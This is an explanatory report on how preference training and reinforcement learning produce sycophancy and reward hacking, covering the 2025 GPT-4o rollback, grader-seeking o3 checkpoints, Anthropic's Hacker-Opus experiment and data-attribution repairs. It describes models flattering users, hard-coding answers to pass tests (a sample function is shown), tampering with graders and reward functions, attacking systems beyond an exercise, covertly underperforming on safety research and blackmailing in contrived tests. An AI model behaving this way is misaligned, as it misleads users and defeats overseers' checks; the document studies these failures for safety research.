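The main reward scores the honest answer higher by the same margin throughout, but it counts for less as the other rewards are added. Adding either one alone leaves the honest answer ahead, so a team that tested them one at a time would see no problem. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, and reinforcement learning starts to make flattery more likely. In this example, that happens when the added rewards make up more than about 29% of the total.

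OpenAI has not published its actual reward weights, and the second added reward here stands for anything else that pushes the same way. Memory may have done so for some users, although OpenAI had no evidence that it broadly increases sycophancy.

The reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may also have been unusually easy to exploit. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thinks it likely that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings and that the policy then overoptimised against it. He can easily see why a frustrated user clicks thumbs-down, but has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

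### What the checks found

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
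| Expert testing | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Not part of the release process |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions, and the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores went into A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

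The A/B test result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the test counted thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A good score therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked. Meta had the same problem when it judged Llama 2-Chat with its own reward models. If users like flattery, choosing the most popular of several candidates also favours the most flattering one.

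Accounts differ on how much the expert testers noticed. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had identified the fault before the launch, even if nobody formally recorded it.

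OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy. Its Model Spec already discouraged the behavior, its researchers were working on related problems, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Without such a test, OpenAI had to weigh good results from its evaluations and A/B tests against its testers' subjective impressions. It went with the results and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) agreed, and called letting those results overrule the testers the biggest miss.

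### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback did not get rid of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March and one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in maths, science and coding, so OpenAI accepted the known fault and made GG the default again.

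OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- For some updates, it would first let volunteers try the model and give feedback.
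- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

In the first account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback. By September 2026, it was requiring GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment evaluations before making the model widely available to its own staff.

### Does preference training make models sycophantic?

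Showing that preference training generally promotes sycophancy takes more evidence than one bad update. The best-known early test is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data Anthropic had collected for its early chat models, and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the annotators' choices.

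Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer annotators would prefer. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthfulness, which can conflict with matching the user's beliefs when the user is wrong.

The researchers tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions, comparing a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a truthful one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions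 got harder.

This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 according to a similar reward model. The crowdworkers also did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their mistakes show that a persuasive falsehood can fool people, but not that people enjoy agreement with their own views.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. With best-of-n sampling, however, choosing from more answers made it less likely to repeat mistakes or to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so pre-training or SFT must have contributed too.

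A later theory explains why the effect can go either way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a user with a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that don't. Because the ideal RLHF policy reweights each answer by e^(reward / β), the probability of agreeing changes by

p(1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / m_all

Here p is the original probability of agreeing, and each m is the average of e^(reward / β) over the agreeing answers, the correcting answers or all answers. Suppose the original model agrees 30% of the time and m is twice as large for agreeing answers as for correcting ones. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2 − 1) / 1.3, or about 0.16, so the tuned model agrees 46% of the time. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, the same rewards would raise that to 2%, so a model that almost always corrects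 the user before tuning is fairly well protected against this shift.

Because of the exponential, the effect also depends on how strong the optimisation is. A reward model may prefer corrections on average but give a few agreeing answers very high scores. Gentle optimisation then reduces sycophancy, but strong optimisation can increase it because those few answers come to dominate the average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement. They took a set of factual questions in which the user suggested something false or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Across all the prompts, a model tuned with PPO was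 more sycophantic than its SFT version.

Preference training does not always make a model more sycophantic. In these experiments, the rewards favoured correction on most prompts. But on a sizeable minority they did not, and further training on the same rewards would make the model more sycophantic on those prompts.

### Who gives the rating?

With the thumbs reward, unlike most of the data in these experiments, the person rating the answer is always the person who asked. This may matter a lot. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped develop RLHF, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues make the same conjecture. A user with a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that agree with it, whereas an independent rater may not share it. Shapira and colleagues did not test this.

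Independent raters might not solve the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can develop the same bias. The usual check on label quality is whether raters agree, so it would miss a bias they share.

The evidence is stronger that people like being told they are right about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight turns, those with the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced they had been right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Across this and two related experiments, with 2,405 participants in all, people rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to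 use it again. A reward based on such ratings would favour sycophantic answers, even though they made people less willing to make amends.

### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy while training its next main model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores (lower is better) on a fixed set of conversations of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons first. Because of that training, GPT-5's low scores partly measure how well it learned to satisfy the grader. The early results from real use are more convincing. In a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

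Those results suggest that tuning a chat model on feedback doesn't have to make it sycophantic, since the same kind of training reduced flattery when the reward directly penalized it. But the comparison can't show how bad the April update was, because the baseline was a later version of GPT-4o.

Other models of the period were still quick to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 of them, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster in the sample to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used philosophical questions with two possible answers. The open models Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 59.7% and 84% of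 the time, respectively. These two rates overstate the user's influence, because even a model that ignored the user would match some opinions by chance.

These numbers can't be put on one scale because one test counts endorsements of bad behaviour, another counts matching opinions, and others check whether a model abandons a correct answer when challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion changes the result substantially, and that researchers often rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against human perception. A developer can still compare two versions on the same test, and OpenAI needed that kind of comparison in April 2025.

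### Bad reward, missing test or popular product?

OpenAI mainly blames a bad mix of rewards. That explanation is plausible, and the experiments on human preferences support it, but OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and did not report an ablation. In an ablation, a team would retrain the April version several times, each time leaving out one change, such as the thumbs reward, to see which changes mattered. OpenAI also did not publish the A/B results or a sycophancy score for the withdrawn model.

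OpenAI's two accounts don't quite match. In the first, it describes thumbs ratings as something it already used to teach its models, while in the second it calls them an additional reward introduced by this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had used the ratings less directly before. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that teams inside the company found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they give no measurements either.

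The lack of a sycophancy test explains why OpenAI released the model better than it explains why the model was flattering. Lambert emphasises this reading, arguing that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it improved its evaluations. He rejects the suspicion that it made the model flattering on purpose. A sycophancy score would probably have strengthened the testers' case, but they had already raised concerns, so the launch also depended on how much OpenAI was willing to trust qualitative evidence.

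The third possibility is that many users did prefer the flattering model and OpenAI overruled them. The A/B test, the daily return rate, and the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues all suggest this. But complaints began as soon as the update was public, although the most vocal users may not have been typical. People may also enjoy flattery in a single answer but tire of it over a week. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

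Whether the update was overoptimised depends on the gold standard used to judge it. The A/B test suggests that the training worked if the standard is what users choose in the short term. But if the standard is users' longer-term interests, or the Model Spec, a higher reward no longer meant better behaviour.

Some users still wanted a warmer model after the update. They complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI soon made it friendlier. According to a statement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the changes would include touches such as "Good question", and internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

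## Can flawed rewards change a model's conduct outside the task?

OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o partly for answers that users liked, and the model learned to flatter. A model can't flatter a program that checks code, but it can trick the program in other ways. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

### Passing the test without solving the problem

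Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The task comes in an environment, which also includes the model's files and tools and the program that scores its work. Here the scoring program runs two tests. The list 3, 8, 5 should give 8, and the list 12, 4 should give 12. This function passes both:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 8, 5]:
        return 8
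    return 12
```

It returns 12 for every list but one, so it is useless, yet it gets the same reward as a correct program. On a task this easy, a model gains little by cheating. It gains more when an honest attempt will probably fail, and most when the task is broken. If a typo makes the second test expect 4, every correct program fails, and only a program written to fit the test can pass.

Suppose one attempt in 16 cheats this way, and training scores each attempt against the group's average, as in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues. If the cheating attempt earns a reward of 1 and the honest ones earn 0, the average is 1/16, so the cheating attempt scores about +0.94 and the 15 honest ones about −0.06 each. The update then makes the cheat more likely and everything else less likely.

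*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of reward-seeking in training checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. One checkpoint found a file called grader.py in its workspace and added irrelevant text-handling code because the grader checked for it. Another disregarded a user's request for an odd number because metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The researchers chose these examples for clarity, so the examples don't show how often this behavior occurs.

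More tests would catch the bad function above. It is harder to tell whether a model that has learned such tricks will also behave differently on tasks with no test to cheat.

### Three days of training undone

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared in tasks whose prompts didn't. The model had also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned this behaviour, changed the environments and resumed training.

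A stray code comment does little harm, but this is a clear case of a habit spreading beyond the tasks that taught it.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. An automated review flagged suspect ones, but a person had to judge each one. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system.

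During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and returned them only after they were fixed. The problems ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, so this figure is not the share of environments in which Claude cheated. It may also understate the share that were flawed, because Anthropic says that human reviewers had dismissed some flagged environments as false alarms and that its checks miss others.

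The freeze was separate from a later pause in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after its models breached Hugging Face, and that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as one source of the problem.

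### Training a model on the faulty environments

According to Højmark and colleagues, a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers found that training a model on overt reward hacking makes it misbehave more on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

How the cheat is framed during training also affects the model's conduct outside the task. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour. For the function above, the instruction might say that the code only has to pass the tests. The model can still learn to special-case the list, but doing so now follows its instructions, so training is less likely to make it ignore instructions elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy, because the training can still generalise in unwanted ways.

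Anthropic published a larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, in August 2026. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They put the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, through simulated security exercises, in which another language model made up the output of every command.

One exercise drew on an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute. Hacker-Opus was told that it had access to the real internet and that it was not permitted to target anything outside the exercise. It attacked a third party's systems even after describing them as real. In a simulation of the Hugging Face breach, it stole credentials, moved from machine to machine, looked for the answer key on Hugging Face and tried to hijack the grader. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy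 a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons.

The checkpoint from which Hacker-Opus started never launched an unauthorised attack, so the extra training caused the change. This comparison can't show whether the cheating was responsible, because Hacker-Opus also had more reinforcement learning of every kind. A second copy trained for just as long on repaired environments would have shown that. Anthropic's public models are a partial substitute, since none of those tested behaved as badly in the same simulations, but they also had training intended to make them behave well, which could also explain the difference.

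The experiment was also unusual in that all 80 environments were hackable, whereas a normal training run contains some flawed environments among many sound ones. It shows how far the damage can go, but is much weaker evidence of how far it has gone in any released model. Qi and colleagues conclude only that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. The team found no sign of self-preservation, sabotage of research or efforts to gain reward beyond the task. This makes the fault hard to find, and one of the researchers remarked that ordinary alignment tests barely reveal it. Anthropic also admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in the summer's incidents. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted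 solution.

### Habit or aim?

Hacker-Opus often wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to satisfy the grader. If that account is accurate, the model had learned to seek reward, which is more general than learning a set of tricks. A model that has only learned tricks repeats what earned reward before, but a reward-seeking model acts on its prediction of what the grader will reward, so its behaviour should change whenever that prediction does.

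Højmark and colleagues devised a way to measure this difference. They generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and blog posts, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one thing, and a similar number in which another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same tasks. If the two copies behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model gives more weight.

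The documents have to describe both the grader's preferences and the users'. A model that learned only that the grader likes a certain coding style might assume that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers ran into this problem in early trials. They also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that as a test.

In one coding task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often two o3 checkpoints broke it.

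| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint sided with the grader in both conditions and was honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. The 9% is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, since it comes from the condition in which the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

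The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had learned from any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing didn't make the model less honest, while the opposite belief made it much more honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because they mention honesty so often.

The upward trend also appeared in 14 coding evaluations of choices with no ethical stakes, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership and a made-up EU law, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other.

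Someone reading the model's reasoning would have missed much of this. On the team's reward-seeking tests, the two checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% and 32% of transcripts, which suggests that little changed between them.

The same method shows a link between cheating and reward-seeking. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in versions that other researchers had trained to reward hack.

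These o3 checkpoints came from a run focused on capabilities and had no safety training, so they were not the o3 that people used. A single run also can't show that all reinforcement learning has this effect. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a related trend in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The model covertly did worse work on safety research than on matched capabilities research, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning.

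Reward-seeking also makes good test results harder to trust, since a model that seeks high scores will behave well if it predicts that good behaviour scores highly. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of test runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41% to 51% of Astra's samples included a remark that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates, from only three days of testing, were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

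### Why would training select for it?

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, along with the traits that produced it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research and others, 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

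A simple selection rule, of the kind biologists use for competing species, is enough to show the idea:

new share = old share × (strategy's average reward ÷ average reward of all attempts)

The change in a strategy's share therefore depends on two things: how common it already is and how much better than average it scores.

In a hypothetical case, an ordinary honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.5, and two strategies can raise it. The first exploits a bug in one environment, adding 0.4 to the reward there and nothing elsewhere. The second is to work out what the grader checks, which adds 0.1 in every environment.

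| Number of environments | Average reward using the trick | Average reward from studying the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

With one environment, the trick easily outcompetes studying the grader. With ten, studying the grader earns about 1.11 times as much as the trick (0.60 / 0.54), and its share grows relative to the trick's by that factor in each update. Even if it starts out ten times rarer, it becomes as common as the trick after about 22 updates.

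The example leaves out the important fact that a real model can learn to use a trick only where it works. It also doesn't imply that training should be less varied, since variety teaches a model general skills. But it does show how fixing individual bugs could leave reward-seeking in place, because fixing a bug removes the advantage of the trick but not the advantage of studying the grader.

In an earlier toy model from *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that would do equally well under selection during training, and says it is "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

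### Could the examples be to blame?

If reinforcement learning selects among traits the model already has, the earlier training stages also deserve attention. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes this case with a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which traits from pre-training and SFT influence what reinforcement learning later strengthens.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team goes further, at least for its own models. For *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, the team gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only Gemini's usual SFT, then compared them with the finished models on alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and a test of reward hacking. In the reward hacking test, the model had to optimise a solution against a timing script that it couldn't edit, and an automated judge counted how often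 it cheated. The SFT-only models scored much like the finished ones on all four.

The Google DeepMind team had expected a different result, and it warns against applying this one to other developers' models or even to future versions of Gemini. The result is also compatible with the o3 findings, because the two companies train their models differently and none of Google DeepMind's tests changed what the model believed about its grader. Two models can cheat equally often even though only one of them would stop if it thought the grader disapproved.

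*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, traced two traits of Gemini 3 Flash to the answers used in fine-tuning. The model tends to doubt that the year is really 2026, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived scenario. The team fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, a model that shows neither trait. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but they largely did not when the team used Olmo's original answers to the same prompts.

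The team had to replace only a few of Gemini's answers to remove two of the traits. Date confusion disappeared after it replaced the answers to the 734 prompts where either model had mentioned a date, and blackmail disappeared after it replaced the answers to 540 prompts involving role-play. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, hardly depended on which model had written the answers, so SFT answers don't explain all the traits.

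SFT and reinforcement learning are not fully separate causes, because the teacher model that writes the SFT answers has usually been through reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's team points out that when reinforcement learning gives a teacher a trait, that trait becomes easier to pass on. In a loop like Seed1.5-VL's, a bad habit learned in a faulty environment could therefore reach the next version through its SFT data, as Llama 2-Chat's loss of rhyming probably did. Google DeepMind traced blackmail and date confusion through SFT answers, but did not do the same for reward hacking.

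## What limits the damage, and when should tuning stop?

A fault can keep coming back if one version's answers carry it into the next version's training data. Pooling old comparisons, restarting from the SFT model, mixing in pre-training text and penalising KL divergence all limit the damage from tuning, but none protects every property of the model. Developers can also blend the weights of several models, combine several reward models or repair the data. These remedies differ greatly in their drawbacks and in what they preserve.

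### Blending the weights

A tuned model has the same set of weights as its starting model, with different values, so a developer can mix the two:

blended weight = (1 − η) × starting weight + η × tuned weight

If a weight was 0.20 before tuning and 0.30 after, blending the two with η = 0.5 gives 0.25. Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so a blend may keep most of the gain in reward while recovering most of a lost skill, or it may lose most of the gain and recover little of the skill. The developer has to test a few values of η but doesn't have to train anything.

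Another kind of blend averages the weights of models from separate runs that started from the same model. Suppose the useful change to a weight is +0.10, and two runs that saw the prompts in different orders change it by +0.14 and +0.06. The average is +0.10, because the accidental parts cancel. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a flaw in the reward, since both runs learn to exploit it.

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) combined these ideas for RLHF in *WARP*. During each run, they measured the KL penalty from a moving average of the policy's own weights, which let the policy move further over time. They then merged separately tuned policies, interpolated the result back towards the starting model and began the next round from there. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, an older technique called WiSE-FT inspired the interpolation step.

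*WARP* mainly showed that Google's Gemma models could get more reward at a given KL divergence. This is only indirect evidence that the models kept their other skills, because a low KL divergence doesn't protect skills that the training prompts don't use. Merging also requires at least two full reinforcement learning runs per round.

Later results were less encouraging. When Wolf and colleagues used the same interpolation between rounds, their worst runs never recovered from early overoptimisation. Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, averaging the weights of three specialist models was by far the worst way to combine them, probably because averaging cuts each model's changes to a third. Averaging therefore seems better suited to repeated runs on the same task than to models that have learned different things.

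### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. The hope is that an answer that fools one of them won't fool the rest. How well this works depends on how far their errors agree. If m reward models have equally large errors with correlation ρ, then

variance of the average error = variance of one model's error × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

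With five models and independent errors, the typical error falls to 45% of its original size. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 77%, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 71%.

Taking the lowest score from several reward models has the same weakness, because it only helps if at least one of them doesn't share the error. Suppose three reward models give a gushing reply 4.0, 3.6 and 3.9, and a plain one 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9. The gushing reply still wins, by 3.6 to 2.9. If one model had given it 2.0, the plain reply would have won. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to make the same mistakes on the kinds of answers that annotators never judged. Using different base models or different annotators should make the errors less alike, but it costs more and can't remove a bias that all the annotators share.

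An ensemble also has to run every reward model on every answer. Averaging the models' weights into a single model avoids this. But in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, neither approach beat a single reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far, so a team with a limited budget should probably buy fresh labels first.

### Tracing a fault to preference pairs

Repairing the data is more direct, if someone can find the examples responsible. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the preference data, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo models. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, used them to trace several faults.

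Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with harmful requests that it had refused after SFT, if the request included a formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit. Goodfire took 150 prompts that triggered the fault and recorded the SFT model's activations, the numbers inside the network, as it processed the harmful answer and the refusal. Goodfire averaged the differences between the two to get a direction for the fault. It then subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's for each of the 378,000 pairs in the DPO data, and ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched that direction. In the top pairs, the chosen answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

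Goodfire changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO from the SFT model each time.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | None found in maths, instruction-following or excessive refusal |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Small drop in maths |
| Remove data from the worst four of 20 source models | 84% | None found in maths |

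Once Goodfire had the direction, ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for having a language model judge them. Neither figure includes retraining, which a team has to repeat for every fix it tests.

### Predicting the fault before training

That method needs a known fault to start from. In a second study, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what DPO would change before running it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as refusal or bold type. If a feature is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, training should strengthen it.

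They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci, the set of about 260,000 pairs used to tune Olmo 3. For features across the whole data set, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in what actually changed (an R² of 0.9). For behaviours tied to a particular kind of prompt, they explained 58%. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

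One prediction was that DPO would weaken the model's refusals, and it did. Bhalla and colleagues compared several repairs on four models. One removed the 5% of pairs in which the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused most clearly. Another, called reward shaping, kept every pair but added a term to the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(DPO margin + λ × (refusal score of chosen answer − refusal score of rejected answer))

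Here σ turns a margin into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The DPO margin starts at zero, which gives the chosen answer a probability of 50%. Suppose λ is −2 and the refusal scores differ by one. If the chosen answer complied, the extra term is +2 and the probability starts at 88%, so the pair pushes on the weights about a quarter as hard as it would without the term. If the chosen answer refused, the pair pushes about 1.8 times as hard. Reward shaping can therefore make a model refuse more than the original data would have, which filtering can't do as directly.

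| Version | Harmful answers | Harmless requests answered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, SFT only | 12.0% | 89.6% | 54.1% |
| With ordinary DPO | 13.2% | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| With DPO, 5% of pairs removed | 5.8% | 93.2% | 63.3% |
| With DPO and reward shaping | 1.4% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT only | 9.0% | 90.0% | 58.8% |
| With ordinary DPO | 14.3% | 100.0% | 69.8% |
| With DPO, 5% of pairs removed | 5.1% | 97.6% | 68.8% |
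| With DPO and reward shaping | 3.4% | 96.4% | 68.9% |

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary for a general audience, describes training on the repaired data as improving both safety and performance. Accuracy held up well, but models trained with either repair answered fewer harmless requests than models trained with ordinary DPO. With reward shaping, the smaller Olmo model refused nearly one in five. The larger model's results are more trustworthy because the team tried only one setting of each repair on it, while the smaller model's figures are the best of several settings.

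The repairs worked much less well on narrow behaviours. DPO made the Llama model flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, invent links to resources on sensitive topics, name the benchmark a question came from, and write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The best repair reduced all four behaviours on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was partial. Removing the fan fiction pairs didn't stop DPO from strengthening that behaviour. The team later found a much larger group of such stories in the SFT data.

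A repair can also change behavior it wasn't meant to change. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted a single formatting habit, such as bold type, the model usually used fewer tables and emojis too. This side effect might be welcome with formatting, but it would be a problem if a repair aimed at flattery also removed ordinary politeness.

Goodfire is building these methods into a product, so independent tests would be valuable. For now, outsiders can run such tests only on models with open training data.

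### Why deleting examples can fail

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a more discouraging result in June 2026, when deleting the prompts behind Gemini 3 Flash's date confusion and blackmail barely affected either trait. Google DeepMind considered seven explanations, which fall into five groups:

- The filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the model generalises from them.
- The model picks up the trait from answers that have nothing to do with it, an effect known as subliminal learning.
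- The model infers what sort of assistant would have written all these answers and takes on that assistant's other traits. It may have met this character in pre-training or pieced it together from the fine-tuning data.
- The prompts are to blame, either because they leave the right behaviour open or because some of them cause strange generalisation.
- Pre-training has already fixed the trait.

Changing the answers but keeping the same prompts removed date confusion and blackmail, which counts against the last two groups for those traits. Subliminal learning is also unlikely, because researchers associate it with a teacher and student that share initial weights, and these two didn't. The model also doesn't seem to learn a single "Gemini" character, since the traits responded differently to the same changes. The team couldn't decide between mild examples and a more complicated version of the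 character explanation.

Blackmail was especially hard to contain. It increased even when only 89 of 10,000 prompts used Gemini's answers and the rest used answers from Olmo's data. Those 89 were prompts where one of the models had refused a request.

Goodfire's filter may have worked better because it was applied during DPO rather than SFT. OLMo 2 already refused the harmful requests before DPO, so removing the pairs that rewarded compliance left the refusals in place. A base model going into SFT doesn't yet have a settled way of responding, so the examples left after filtering can determine how it behaves. In both studies, though, changing what the examples taught worked better than removing them.

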